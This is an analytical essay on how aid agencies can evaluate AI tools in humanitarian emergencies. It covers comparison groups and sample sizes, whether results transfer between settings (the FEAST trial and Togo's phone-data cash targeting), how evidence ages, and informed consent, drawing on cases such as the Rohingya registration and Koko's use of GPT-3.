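Some harms from an AI system also look the same as harms from the crisis. An agency can recognise a wrong address by checking it, much as doctors could recognise a transfusion reaction. But if 20 of 1,000 sick users die during a cholera outbreak, the agency can't tell from the logs whether 15 or 25 would have died without the chatbot. Finding out requires a comparison group, often a very large one. A trial needs about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 65% in the share of people who reach a clinic. It needs about 23,500 in each to have the same chance of detecting a doubling of deaths from one to two in 1,000.

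For rare harms, actively looking for cases is usually more practical. Staff can phone a random sample of users, including those who stopped using the chatbot, and ask clinics and community leaders about people who can't be reached by phone. If they follow up 500 users thoroughly enough to find any serious harm, and find none, the upper limit on the rate of serious harm is one in 167. That is lower than the limit from 3,000 conversations in which only one harm in ten would be detected.

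An agency can also estimate how many harmful answers it misses by searching the same conversations in two ways. Suppose staff read the logs and find 30 harmful answers, while a separate team phones users and finds 20, of which 6 are also on the first list. The staff found 6 of the phone team's 20, or 30%, so their 30 harmful answers are probably about 30% of the total, which would be around 100. The estimate will be too low if both searches miss the same people, such as those who can't describe what went wrong and have since lost their phones.

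### Comparison groups that suit an emergency

An agency can rarely launch a tool everywhere on the same day, so the places still waiting for it can serve as a comparison group. In a staggered rollout, an agency might introduce a chatbot in three of its twelve camps each month, drawing lots for the order. In the second month, it compares the six camps that have the chatbot with the six still waiting. If fighting gets worse that month, it can affect both groups, so the agency is less likely to mistake the effects of the fighting for those of the chatbot. An agency can also draw lots among individuals and compare those who get the tool first with those on a waiting list.

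Sometimes the agency has to randomise whole sites instead of individuals. Wilder and Zhou point out that an algorithm may operate across a whole hospital or service centre, where nobody can limit it to particular people. Comparing individuals within one camp would also miss the harm a chatbot does to non-users by crowding a clinic.

Randomising sites takes more people, however, because people in the same camp tend to have similar outcomes. The numbers grow by a factor of

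$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where *m* is the number of people studied at each site and *ρ* measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. With 100 people per site and a *ρ* of 0.05, the factor is almost 6. The 1,500 people in each group become about 9,000, spread over 90 sites. Few agencies have that many, so they will often do better to randomise people when they can and to survey nearby clinics for side effects.

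Shortages also create comparison groups. When an Ebola centre in Liberia ran short of its usual malaria drug, it gave 71 patients a different one. Lee and colleagues report that 51% of them died, compared with 64% of the patients on the usual drug. The centre did not assign the drugs at random, so the result is only a reason to study the second drug further. A lottery would have made the evidence much stronger. An agency with too few staff to supervise a chatbot for everyone could use a lottery to decide who gets access.

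None of these designs would suit the first hours after an earthquake, and Seita is right that conventional study designs are often impossible in humanitarian settings. But many crises last for months or years, and a staggered start adds little work for an agency that would have to start gradually anyway.

### A waiting list in Afghanistan

*Can Digital Aid Deliver During Humanitarian Crises?* (Callen, Fajardo-Steinhäuser and colleagues, 2024) shows that a waiting-list trial is feasible even in a setting as difficult as Afghanistan under Taliban rule. The study tested whether a technology other than AI would work for people who had little experience of it. It covered 2,409 very poor households headed by women in Kabul, Herat and Mazar-i-Sharif. Each household was to receive about $45 every two weeks for two months, as a voucher on a mobile phone. The researchers randomly assigned 1,208 households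 to start in November 2022 and the other 1,201 to start in January 2023.

While the first group was being paid and the second was waiting, women in the first group skipped meals on 0.76 fewer days a week than women in the second, and their children were 11.7 percentage points less likely to have skipped a meal in the past week. Only three women in the first group never used the money. Before seeing the results, analysts, officials and academics had predicted on average that 43% of the women would be able to use the payments. Expert opinion was a poor substitute for a test here, and would have counted against a useful programme.

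The study addressed several of the problems above. About 99% of the women answered the follow-up surveys, so missing answers could barely change the results. The researchers published their analysis plan in advance, which stopped them from picking whichever outcome looked best. They also told a randomly chosen half of the women the purpose of the survey, to check whether women were saying what they thought donors wanted to hear, and found no sign that this changed the answers. Finally, they looked for diversion of aid. Fewer than 2% of the women in the first group reported that someone had tried to take their money, and the rate was not significantly different among the women still waiting.

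The study's safeguards would suit an AI trial too. An ethics committee at the London School of Economics approved the study, and the women gave informed consent. Female interviewers told them they could skip any question and that their answers would not affect their aid. Elected community councils chose the households and kept the Taliban from influencing the choice. The team met every week and had committed to stopping the programme, the study or both if people came to harm. The aid organisation also ran its own interviews as a check on the researchers.

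The second group went hungry for two more months because it had to wait. That delay is easy to defend if an agency could not have paid everyone at once, but much harder if it already had the money. A waiting list for an unproven chatbot is less of a problem if those waiting keep the help they already have. The Afghan team spent several months preparing and relied on working phones, shops and food markets, so its success doesn't show that a similar trial is possible in a city under bombardment.

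### Higher standards for papers on AI deployments

Researchers who deploy AI for social purposes have often treated the launch as the end of their work. Wilder and Zhou argue that conferences reward this by favouring papers about deploying new methods, without always requiring evidence that the methods helped. They want higher standards, partly for an ethical reason. People in a field experiment bear its effects, so researchers owe them a design that makes their participation useful.

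Wilder and Zhou propose that what a paper may claim should depend on how the deployment was run. A pilot is too small and changeable to measure impact, so researchers should report only whether the system was feasible to use and what obstacles they met. Before a randomised trial, they should register their plan publicly, work out how large an effect the trial could detect, and justify their choice of outcomes. If they can't randomise, they should at least report how outcomes were changing before the launch and whether the mix of people changed afterwards. Wilder and Zhou also want conferences to make authors declare whether they registered their plans in advance.

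A health programme in India illustrates why these demands are reasonable. ARMMAN, a non-profit, sends recorded health advice to pregnant women and new mothers by phone, but many stop listening. Its staff can personally call only a few each week, so an AI system picks whom to call. *Decision-Focused Evaluation* (Verma, Verma and colleagues, 2023) describes a seven-week study in 2021 with 23,000 women in three groups. In the first, the AI chose whom to call. In the second, staff called women in the order they had registered, and in the third, nobody got a personal call. Without the second group, researchers could not have separated the value of the AI's choices from the value of a phone call.

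In the first study, in 2021, the AI reduced the loss of listeners by about 30% compared with no calls. In two further studies in 2022, its benefit was not significant. In one of them, the AI's predictions were more accurate than in 2021 but it did less good, so accuracy was a poor guide to the system's value. If ARMMAN had stopped measuring after the first study, it would have kept believing that the AI reduced the loss by 30%. The studies also measured whether women listened to more than 30 seconds of a message in a week, not whether they or their babies were healthier. Wilder and Zhou would ask for evidence linking listening to health.

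Their standards apply to academic papers, but aid agencies mostly describe their AI projects in blog posts and annual reports that no reviewer checks. Donors could do this checking by asking the same questions before they pay for an expansion: what the agency compared its results with, how many people it lost track of, and how hard it looked for harm.

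## Whether results from one crisis hold elsewhere

Expanding the use of a tool usually means taking it to new places, and even a sound result describes only the place where it was measured. For instance, Ebola patients who received ZMapp died more than twice as often in the Congo trial as in the West African one. An agency that moves a chatbot to another camp, or a company that sells it to hospitals in rich countries, can correct for some differences with simple arithmetic, but others require a new test.

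### A different mix of questions

Suppose a chatbot gets 5% of routine questions wrong, such as when a clinic opens, and 30% of legal questions. In the camp where the agency tested it, 90% of questions are routine and 10% are legal, so the overall error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30%, or 7.5%. If the agency then used it in a border town where half the questions are legal, the rate would be 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30%, or 17.5%. People in the town would get wrong answers more than twice as often, even though the chatbot is no worse at either kind of question.

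Statisticians call this correction reweighting. In general,

$$R_{new}=\sum_k q_k\,e_k$$

where *k* numbers the types of question, $q_k$ is the share of type *k* in the new place, and $e_k$ is the error rate for that type in the old place. The formula works for types of people as well as types of question, and for benefits as well as errors.

The new figure is less certain than the old one because it relies heavily on cases that were rare in the test. If the agency marked 1,000 answers, only 100 were about legal questions, and 30 errors in 100 are consistent with a true error rate from 21% to 40%. The overall error rate in the border town could therefore be between about 13% and 23%.

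Aiken and colleagues used a form of reweighting in Togo. Only 35% of the phone numbers they selected for a survey led to a completed interview, so they gave more weight to people who resembled those who hadn't answered. Someone whose phone use suggested a one-in-five chance of answering would count as five people. This can correct for phone owners who are busy or suspicious, but not for people without phones, because the survey includes none of them to weight.

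The formula also assumes that the error rate for each type of question stays the same, which often isn't true:

- If people in the new place speak another language, the agency has no error rate for questions in that language.
- If the government changes its asylum rules, answers that were correct last month become wrong, and the 30% no longer applies to legal questions.
- On a poor connection, people may send shorter messages and receive only part of a reply, such as the route but not the warning.
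- Different staff may catch fewer mistakes. If 20% of drafts are wrong and checkers catch nine in ten of these, 2% of clients get a wrong answer. If tired new checkers catch only half, 10% do.
- If the supplier updates the model, every error rate in the formula describes a system that nobody is using any more.

The agency can check the assumption by collecting a few hundred questions from the new place and scoring each type of chatbot answer separately before anyone relies on them. If about 30% of the legal answers are wrong there too, the old evidence is probably still useful.

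### Fluid for African children in shock

It is harder to tell whether a treatment's effect will hold elsewhere, as doctors found after the FEAST trial. In medicine, shock means blood flow is too weak to supply the organs. Doctors usually treat it with a bolus, a large dose of fluid given quickly into a vein. According to Imperial College London's *Mortality after Fluid Bolus in African Children with Severe Infection*, training programmes recommended up to 60 ml per kilogram of body weight within 15 minutes, or up to 600 ml for a 10 kg toddler.

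Doctors in rich countries widely followed this advice, and WHO-endorsed training was spreading it to poor ones. But Kiguli, Akech and colleagues (2014) write in *WHO guidelines on fluid resuscitation in children* that the evidence was mostly expert opinion based on two case series from a single specialist hospital.

*Mortality after fluid bolus in African children with severe infection* (Maitland, Kiguli and colleagues, 2011) tested rapid infusions of fluid, called boluses, at six hospitals without intensive care in Uganda, Kenya and Tanzania. The children had a fever, signs of poor circulation, and either impaired consciousness or trouble breathing. All got standard treatment, including slow maintenance fluids. The researchers randomly assigned them to a bolus of albumin solution (albumin is a blood protein), a bolus of salt water, or no bolus, which was ordinary care in the region.

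| Group | Children | Died within 48 hours | Died within four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albumin bolus | 1,050 | 10.6% | 12.2% |
| Saline bolus | 1,047 | 10.5% | 12.0% |
| No bolus | 1,044 | 7.3% | 8.7% |

The monitoring committee recommended stopping recruitment before the trial reached its planned 3,600 children. A bolus raised the risk of death within 48 hours by 45% (plausible range 13% to 86%), or about one extra death for every 30 children treated.

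Doctors could easily have missed this harm without a control group. Boluses relieved the signs of shock more often than standard treatment alone, so a doctor at the bedside would have seen many children improve. But children who got a bolus were then more likely to die of cardiovascular collapse.

The result contradicted what doctors had been taught, and many doubted that it applied to their own patients. Some attributed the result to malaria, which 57% of the children had. But boluses raised deaths by 3.4 percentage points among children with malaria and by 3.7 points among those without it, so the reweighting formula predicts an increase of 3.7 points in a place with no malaria. Severe anaemia, which 32% of the children had according to *Update on pediatric sepsis*, does not explain the result either, because boluses also harmed children without it.

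Others thought the trial had defined shock too broadly. Only 65 of the children met WHO's stricter definition. Of the 50 who got a bolus, 24 died, as did 3 of the 15 who did not. These numbers are too small to be conclusive, but they give no reason to think that boluses help the sickest children. WHO's 2013 handbook still recommended boluses for children who met its definition, though MSF had revised its guideline in March 2012. Kiguli and colleagues, who had run the trial, called on WHO to reassess the evidence.

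The best objection is that better-equipped hospitals might save a child whom a bolus would otherwise kill. *Causes of death after fluid bolus resuscitation* notes that hospitals in rich countries have ventilators, invasive monitoring and drugs that raise blood pressure. Reweighting the FEAST data cannot show whether these would save such children, because none of the FEAST hospitals had intensive care.

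Current advice therefore depends on whether the hospital has intensive care. In *Surviving Sepsis Campaign International Guidelines for the Management of Sepsis* (Weiss, Peters and Oczkowski, 2026), a panel of 68 experts recommends against a bolus where there is no intensive care, for children with sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) whose blood pressure is not low. It rates the evidence for this as high in certainty. Where intensive care exists, the panel suggests boluses of up to 40–60 ml per kilogram in the first hour for septic shock, based on low-certainty evidence. Poorer hospitals therefore have better evidence to follow than richer ones. *Fluid bolus therapy in pediatric sepsis* acknowledges that a doctor in a rich country who sets FEAST aside has to rely mainly on older studies with weak methods.

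Later trials have not closed this gap. NIH's *Clinical trial finds no difference in fluid treatment options for pediatric sepsis* (2026) reports that a trial of more than 9,000 children in five countries found no meaningful difference between types of fluid, but the trial did not test whether to give a bolus at all. *The SQUEEZE pilot trial*, by a Canadian team, showed that doctors could give children less fluid and start blood-pressure drugs sooner, and led to a larger trial. The pilot was a feasibility study, so it could not show which approach saves more lives.

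The same problem could affect medical AI. A chatbot trained mostly on textbooks from rich countries might recommend a bolus in a clinic without a ventilator, and a benchmark written by doctors in those countries might count the answer as correct.

### Choosing who gets cash in Togo

Togo's emergency cash programme, Novissi, shows how a method's ranking can change even within one country. The government launched it in April 2020 for informal workers in and around the capital, using the voter register to identify them, and paid about 510,000 people. The government then wanted to reach the rural poor, but had money for only 29% of those who registered in the areas it chose.

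Aiken and colleagues helped choose who in Togo could get the money in two steps. They first used wealth estimates from satellite images to find the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units. They then surveyed 8,915 phone subscribers about their living conditions and trained a model to link the answers to hundreds of measures of phone use, such as calls at night and mobile money transfers. The model estimated other subscribers' wealth, and those with the lowest estimates could get the money.

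The table shows the share of the poorest 29% that each method would miss in the rural programme and in a simulated nationwide one.

| Method of choosing recipients | Missed in rural programme | Missed nationwide |
|---|---|---|
| Phone data and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest occupation (farm workers) | 59% | 48% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
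| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Informal occupation (the original rule) | 78% | 76% |
| Household assets | 70% | 46% |
| Ten-question poverty scorecard | No data | 40% |
| Proxy means test | No data | 37% |

A proxy means test, which estimates what a household consumes from a short list of facts such as what it owns, did best nationwide. But Togo could not use any of the last three methods in 2020 because it had no register with the necessary information. Among the methods it could use, machine learning did best in the rural programme but slightly worse than the farm-worker rule nationwide. The two columns are not strictly comparable because they use different surveys and measures of poverty. Even so, a government planning a national programme shouldn't assume that the method that did best in Togo's poorest cantons will do best in its own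 programme.

The model caused only some of the exclusions. It was no more likely to wrongly exclude women than men, but the programme was harder for women to reach because, in rural areas, only 33% of women owned a phone, compared with 71% of men. Of every 100 voters in the eligible cantons, about 40 tried to register and 29 succeeded, after four attempts on average. The model selected 61% of the poorest people who registered. If the poorest voters registered at the same rate as everyone else, the programme reached roughly 18 in 100 of them. An agency copying the programme could therefore gain more by making registration easier than by improving the model.

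Later studies tried the method elsewhere. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely its predictions matched household wealth in four countries, on a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect match. The scores were 0.59 in Togo, 0.44 in Côte d'Ivoire, 0.42 in Malawi and 0.20 in Afghanistan. The Afghan sample covered only 528 rural households in one province, so the low score doesn't show that the method fails in Afghanistan generally. In Togo and Côte d'Ivoire, the method was 20–70% more accurate in national samples than in purely urban or rural ones, because it is easier to tell a city trader from a farmer than one poor farmer from another.

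That finding can be true even though the table shows machine learning's clearest advantage in the poorest rural cantons, because the rival methods lost even more accuracy there. Choosing people by district, for example, does little to identify the poorest people when all the districts are poor.

The method also predicted food security poorly in all four countries, with scores of 0.04 to 0.17. It is better at recognising lasting poverty than sudden hunger, though sudden hunger may be what an agency most needs to know about in a crisis. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2023) found a similar limit in Togo. Surveys showed that the cash had improved recipients' food security and mental health, but estimates from phone data did not show similar effects. A system that can choose recipients may therefore be unable to measure whether the aid helped them.

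In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues compared methods in Bangladesh and Togo and again found that proxy means tests were the most accurate. But phone data were more cost-effective when a programme had little money relative to the number of households it had to screen, because money spent on visiting households can't go to the poor.

### How evidence ages

A result can also stop holding in the place where it was found. When Togo's model and phone records were about 18 months old, the share of chosen people who were among the poorest fell by 5–7 percentage points, which cancelled most of the method's advantage over choosing by district. In addition, 21% of the phone numbers in the 2020 survey had not been on the network in 2019, so a model using the old records could not score their owners.

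Older targeting methods also become less accurate over time. *Moving targets* (Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock, 2023) studied proxy means tests in four African countries over ten years. With fresh data, the average error rate was 42.4%, and it rose by 1.7 percentage points for each year without an update. At that rate, a test using six-year-old data would have an error rate of about 53%. Programmes typically update their data every five to eight years.

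They separate two causes. Data decay happens when a household's circumstances change, for example when it sells its motorbike. Model decay happens when the link between those circumstances and poverty changes, for example when poor families become able to buy motorbikes. Data decay did about three times as much damage, so an agency that retrained its model but kept its old household records would fix only the smaller problem. The researchers recommend updating both the records and the model every one to three years.

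Those figures are for poverty tests and don't measure how quickly a chatbot becomes less reliable, but a chatbot can have both problems. Its list of clinics becomes outdated, and people start asking about things its makers never tested. After each update to the model, an agency can rerun a fixed set of test questions, provided it also keeps the correct answers up to date. This is inexpensive and would reveal many new errors, but it wouldn't show whether people trust the new version too much.

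Findings about how people use an AI tool may still hold after its model is replaced. AI Consult, the tool in the Nairobi clinics, ran on GPT-4o. If the clinics switched to a newer model, the old rate of unsafe alerts would no longer apply, but clinicians who write up their notes after the patient has left would still see the alerts too late.

### Papers that name no place

To judge whether a result applies to its own clients, an agency needs to know where, when and on whom the developers tested the system, and with which version of the model. Many papers don't even make the place clear. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles, 2026) reviewed 112 papers on AI agents for social good, in areas such as disaster response and public health. Of these, 82 (73%) named no place, 16 claimed a broad or global scope, and only 14 named a particular country, city, region or population.

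Only 28 papers reported any deployment or small test, and just five of these were field deployments. Papers that named a place were hardly more likely to report a test than papers that did not.

The review probably overstates the problem, because it classified papers by their titles and abstracts, and some will have described the setting only in the main text. Two language models did much of the classifying, although a person checked the place labels for all 112 papers. Omitting the setting from an abstract is still a problem, because busy aid workers may read only the abstract. Nemkova and colleagues rightly treat a "global" claim as stronger than a local one, because it implies that the AI would work in every language and under every legal system.

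Better reporting would make results easier to apply elsewhere. If a study gave error rates for each type of user or question, another agency could reweight them itself. Wilder and Zhou want researchers to decide in advance which groups they will compare, to guard against chance findings. They also recommend reporting how well a single simple measure predicts the outcome, because another organisation can easily repeat that test on its own data. The Togo study did this with spending on calls and texts. A government with similar records could try that measure first. If it did much better or worse than in Togo, that would be an early warning that the other results might not hold there either.

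### Counting benefits to people elsewhere

People who want to test a system in a crisis often argue that the results will help many others. An ethics committee should count that benefit only to the extent that the results can be expected to hold elsewhere. If a chatbot's error rates depend on one camp's dialect, staff and asylum rules, measuring them will do little for people in other countries. The risks to people in that camp must then be justified mainly by the test's benefits to them.

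FEAST could meet this stricter standard, because it tested how to treat children in hospitals like the ones where it took place. The harm was still severe. About 68 more children died after a bolus than would have died at the control group's rate. Children in similar hospitals benefited from the findings, and researchers in rich countries used them to question their own practice. When results help people elsewhere, those who benefit owe something to the people who bore the risk, whether or not anyone promised it beforehand.

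Some findings apply elsewhere better than others. Signpost found that its chatbot gave people orders, which is a warning to any agency with a chatbot, even though how often this happens may vary by place. Whoever runs a pilot can therefore owe something to the people who took part, even if none of its error rates apply anywhere else. A company would be inconsistent if it told an ethics committee that its pilot will help hospitals around the world, then told people in the camp that the results were too local to be worth anything.

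## Whether people in an emergency can consent

People who run a pilot usually justify its risks partly by saying that the participants agreed to them. In an emergency, participants may be hungry, frightened or ill, and the organisation asking for their agreement may also be feeding them. CIOMS holds that duress does not prevent a voluntary decision, and that severe illness or poverty can threaten consent without ruling it out.

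Many people in crisis have already made harder decisions, such as whether to flee. Whether they can freely consent to a pilot depends largely on what they would lose by refusing, and the agency often controls that.

Little research has examined how well consent works in emergencies. Thomson, Mehta and Robinson (2024), in *Scoping review and thematic analysis of informed consent in humanitarian emergencies*, searched five databases and found 30 relevant articles, most of them reviews of other literature. By their count, only two included an intervention: a survey of people who had gone to work on an Ebola outbreak, and interviews with ethics board members. Neither questioned people receiving aid.

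The review lists 11 problems. Language and culture came up in 14 articles, vulnerability to coercion in 14, security and privacy in 12, and distrust in 10. These counts reflect what researchers write about, not how often consent fails. Thomson and colleagues recommend working with local communities, using alternatives to written forms, speeding up ethics review, asking for consent again as conditions change, and training the staff who ask for it. They also want researchers to disclose commercial interests and report how they obtained consent. In a separate review of almost 500 studies of health in conflict, only 46.6% mentioned informed consent.

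### Information and understanding

The most important fact about an untested chatbot is how often it gives dangerous answers, and the agency doesn't know this yet. The agency can admit that and tell people what it does know, such as which mistakes staff have found and who will read the messages.

People should also be told who profits. Thomson and colleagues describe a study that tried a commercial tuberculosis test on patients' sputum samples. The risk was low and the researchers had not planned to ask for consent, but MSF's Ethics Review Board required them to tell patients that the study had a commercial purpose. A company that uses refugees' messages to improve its chatbot should likewise have to tell them about its commercial purpose.

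People must also understand what they are told, and trauma or a poor translation can make this harder. McElhinney and colleagues warn agencies to look for dropped negations when a model works in a language with little training data. In a consent message, a dropped negation could turn "you do not have to use this" into "you have to use this", so a fluent speaker should check the message before it is used.

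For people who can't read, Thomson and colleagues suggest recordings, pictures and conversation. They also want participants to repeat the main points in their own words, including that taking part is voluntary. Repeating the points tests understanding much better than an "I agree" button, which people press to get to the next screen.

Participants' understanding can also become outdated. CIOMS requires researchers to seek consent again after a substantive change to a study. A new model that behaves differently would count as such a change, but not every software update would.

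### Freedom to refuse and to withdraw

Suppose an agency in one camp adds a chatbot to its working hotline, while an agency in another camp replaces its hotline with a chatbot. People in the two camps may be equally hungry and afraid. But those in the first can refuse the chatbot and be no worse off than before, while those in the second would lose their only source of advice if they refused it.

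A man who wrongly thinks he will lose his rations if he refuses to take part is under the same pressure as someone who really would lose them. Thomson and colleagues note that people who have fled coercive governments may not realise they can decline. CIOMS recommends that when participants depend on the researcher, a neutral person should normally ask for consent. In a camp, that could be a trained local volunteer who has no part in distributing food.

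Fear also affects how people respond to consent forms. Some think a signature makes them legally liable, and a signed form can reveal that someone belongs to a persecuted group. Researchers can instead take spoken consent, sign the form themselves and identify the participant by a number. Typing "yes" to a chatbot can reveal more than a signature, because the chatbot's records may include the person's phone number and location.

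Pressure can also make the evidence less reliable. Thomson and colleagues say that reluctant participants may rush through questions or answer dishonestly. *Ethical standards for mental health and psychosocial support research in emergencies* (Chiumento, Rahman and colleagues, 2017) reports that interviews resembling official procedures can lead people to put on a performance. If a chatbot asks a refugee why she left home, she may give the answer she thinks an asylum officer wants.

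People in an emergency have little time to think about whether to consent. CIOMS says people should have as much time as they need, including time to consult their families, but a mother whose child has a high fever may agree to anything that gets her an answer. An aid agency could ask for her consent on an ordinary day before she needs help, though not while she is queueing to register for aid.

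A person can leave a chatbot pilot by no longer writing to it, but her earlier messages remain, and the agency may have shared them or used them to train a model. Rahman writes in *The UN's refugee data shame, and what needs to be done* that biometric data is virtually impossible to get rid of once an organisation has collected or shared it. An agency could wait a month before sharing new messages or training a model on them, so that people who change their minds can still have them deleted.

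### The Rohingya registration

In 2018, UNHCR and the government of Bangladesh began jointly registering Rohingya refugees, who had fled persecution in Myanmar. They collected fingerprints, iris scans, photographs and family details. Refugees over 12 received a Smart Card, which they needed to get food, health care and other services. By early 2021, Bangladesh had sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names, along with biometric and other data, so that Myanmar could decide who was eligible to return.

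Human Rights Watch (2021) interviewed 24 refugees about whether they had agreed to have their data shared with Myanmar. Twenty-three said that staff told them at registration that they needed a Smart Card to get aid, and did not mention sharing data with Myanmar. One of them later found the box for data sharing ticked "yes" on his receipt, which was in English. Only three of the 24 could read English. The one man who said staff had asked him about sharing told Human Rights Watch, "I could not say no because I needed the Smart Card".

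UNHCR's *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021) gives a different account. It says that staff counselled refugees in their own languages, asked them separately about sharing data with Myanmar, and confirmed each family's consent at least twice before taking signatures. It also says that those who refused got the same aid. But the refugees Human Rights Watch interviewed said they had not signed a form. UNHCR acknowledged to Human Rights Watch that a more thorough explanation might have helped in some cases.

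The interviews cannot show how common the problem was. Myanmar had cleared 21 of the 24 refugees interviewed for return, compared with about 5% of all the names it received. If UNHCR's account is right, people who refused were not on the lists, so choosing interviewees from the lists would tend to leave out those who had understood the question and said no. That still doesn't explain why so many of those interviewed did not remember being asked.

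The number of refusals would help settle the matter, but UNHCR told Human Rights Watch only that the vast majority consented. In November 2018, refugees had protested against the registration, partly because they feared it would lead to forced returns. If hardly anyone refused to share data with Myanmar, many probably didn't understand the question or didn't feel free to say no.

UNHCR said it had found no harm to refugees from the data sharing, and by June 2021 Bangladesh had not forced any Rohingya in the camps to return. But all 21 refugees who had been cleared for return had gone into hiding in other camps because they feared being forced back. Human Rights Watch recommends registering people for aid separately from collecting any data for returns. An agency that wants to use aid records to train an AI system should also ask for consent separately, after people have their cards.

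### Mistaking a test for help

The therapeutic misconception is a participant's belief that a study is designed to give her the best treatment, when it is also designed to produce knowledge. Thomson and colleagues use the term for a related mistake in emergencies, the belief that people may have to join a study to receive aid. They note that this confusion usually benefits researchers, because people who want help sign up.

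Someone who uses an aid agency's chatbot may wrongly think that a caseworker chose the answer for her, that describing her needs to the chatbot puts her on a list for help, or both. The agency may be comparing two versions of the chatbot and have randomly assigned her the worse one.

The misconception is harder to correct than in a trial of a dummy pill, because the chatbot often does help. Telling people the chatbot is "only a test" could make them ignore good advice. The agency could instead ask a sample of users who writes the answers, what happens to their messages and whether their aid would change if they stopped using the chatbot. If 30 out of 100 think they would lose aid, the agency has good reason to doubt that those 30 agreed freely, and should fix the explanation before it enrols anyone else.

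### Koko's experiment with GPT-3

Koko is an online service where people ask one another for emotional support. In January 2023, its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that the service had used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to help support about 4,000 people. According to Gizmodo, the model drafted replies that the person offering support could edit, send or reject.

New England Psychologist's *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users* quotes Morris's claims that people rated the roughly 30,000 AI-assisted messages significantly higher than those written by humans alone, and that response times halved. But Koko withdrew the feature. Morris wrote, "Once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work."

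Many readers took this to mean that Koko had deceived its users. Morris told Gizmodo Australia that users knew about the feature because Koko explained it when they joined and labelled the messages as "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz reports that he also believed the experiment was exempt from informed consent requirements. According to *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns*, he considered consent unnecessary because users had signed the standard user agreement. Koko apparently did not have the experiment independently reviewed.

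Even if every message carried the label, the person seeking support saw it only when the reply arrived, too late to choose a human reply instead. The person offering support had a choice, but could not consent on behalf of the person receiving it. A general user agreement is a poor substitute for consent, because few people would expect it to cover an experiment on how they are comforted.

The dispute also makes the results hard to interpret. If people knew about the AI when they rated the messages, the high ratings are difficult to reconcile with Morris's claim that the feature stopped working once they found out. If they didn't know, the ratings show only how people felt about messages they thought a human had written. Either way, the ratings don't measure whether anyone's mental health improved.

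### When medicine goes ahead without consent

Medicine allows some research without prior consent, under three main arrangements. One is a waiver under CIOMS Guideline 10, which an ethics committee may grant if the research would not be feasible or practicable without it, has important social value and poses no more than minimal risk. The committee must first consider whether researchers could modify the consent process instead. The standard for minimal risk has to be daily life in a safe place, because almost any test would meet a standard based on daily life in a war zone.

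If the data are secure, a waiver of consent could be appropriate for shadow running, or for testing a new model on thousands of old hotline messages whose senders nobody can trace. It could not be appropriate for a chatbot that gives medical advice, because a wrong answer could kill someone. Such a chatbot can also easily ask each user for consent, so the agency could hardly claim that getting consent is impracticable.

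Dropping the signature is a much smaller step than dropping consent, because researchers must normally still ask for consent. Thomson and colleagues list three circumstances in which US rules allow researchers to skip the signed form: when a signature could expose the participant, when the risk is minimal, or when signing is not customary in the participant's community.

US drug regulations have allowed some emergency research without patients' consent since 1996. The exception covers patients in a life-threatening situation who can't consent because of their condition, when available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory. It applies only if the experimental treatment offers them a prospect of direct benefit and doctors need to start it before they can reach a representative of the patient. Researchers must consult the community beforehand, publicise the study and have an independent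 committee monitor the data.

Consultation doesn't give the community a veto under the US rules, but CIOMS Guideline 16 bars the research unless it has substantial community support. It also asks researchers to look for people likely to develop the condition being studied and get their agreement in advance.

An exception of this kind could cover software that helps doctors treat unconscious patients after an explosion, but not a public chatbot, because anyone who can type a question can also say whether they agree to a test.

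Deferred consent means starting the study procedures first and asking for consent as soon as the patient or a representative can decide. The FEAST trial used a version of it, accepting spoken agreement when there was no time for written consent. Under the CIOMS guidelines, patients must then be able to leave the study, and they or their representatives should be able to object to the use of their data. Deferred consent could also suit an AI triage tool used on badly injured people. But consent given later covers only what happens next and the use of the records, so refusing it can't undo the delay for a patient whom the tool wrongly sent to the back of the queue.

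Deferred consent can also distort the results. If 100 of 1,000 patients die before researchers can ask for their consent, and researchers may use only the records of patients who agree, the study will include none of those deaths. The study plan must therefore say how researchers will handle the records of people who die. Thomson and colleagues found no evaluation of deferred consent, or of consent by a third party, in humanitarian emergencies, and they hesitate to recommend either in that setting.

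### Consent under the EU AI Act

Article 61 of the EU AI Act sets out what counts as consent in the real-world tests of high-risk systems that Article 60 allows. Participants must agree freely before they take part, after receiving concise and understandable information about:

- the nature and aims of the test and any inconvenience it may cause
- how the test will run and how long it will last
- their right to refuse or leave without suffering for it
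- how to ask for the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions to be reversed or disregarded
- the test's identification number and whom to contact.

The company must date and document the consent and give each participant a copy.

The right to have an output reversed goes further than medicine usually can, because a dose cannot be taken back. That right would have helped the Afghans whom UNHCR's iris scanner may have wrongly rejected. However, Article 61 does not provide for deferred consent, so it is poorly suited to tests on unconscious patients. A written copy of the consent may also endanger a refugee if a soldier searches their phone.

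### People who never use the system

Testers can get consent only from people they know about and can ask. Togo's model affected many others, because the government had money for only a fixed share of those who registered, so whether one person received cash depended partly on the model's poverty estimates for everyone else. An agency can ask applicants for consent to be scored by a model, but they can't consent freely if refusing means getting nothing. Those who refuse need another way to qualify, such as a home visit.

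What one person reveals can expose others. A woman who asks a chatbot how to get medicine to her brother may disclose where he is hiding. Data can also expose whole communities. Thomson and colleagues mention a concern that figures showing few men of military age in an area could put the women, children and elderly people there at risk of attack. An AI analysis of aid records could reveal the lack of men even if no one in the area used the system.

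McElhinney and colleagues ask agencies to identify people who are affected by a system but never use it, and to consider their interests during design. They also say people have a right to know when automation shapes decisions about them. Knowing this lets people challenge a decision, though it falls short of consent. If the system could do serious harm, the agency also needs an ethics committee to examine the risks to people who never use it.

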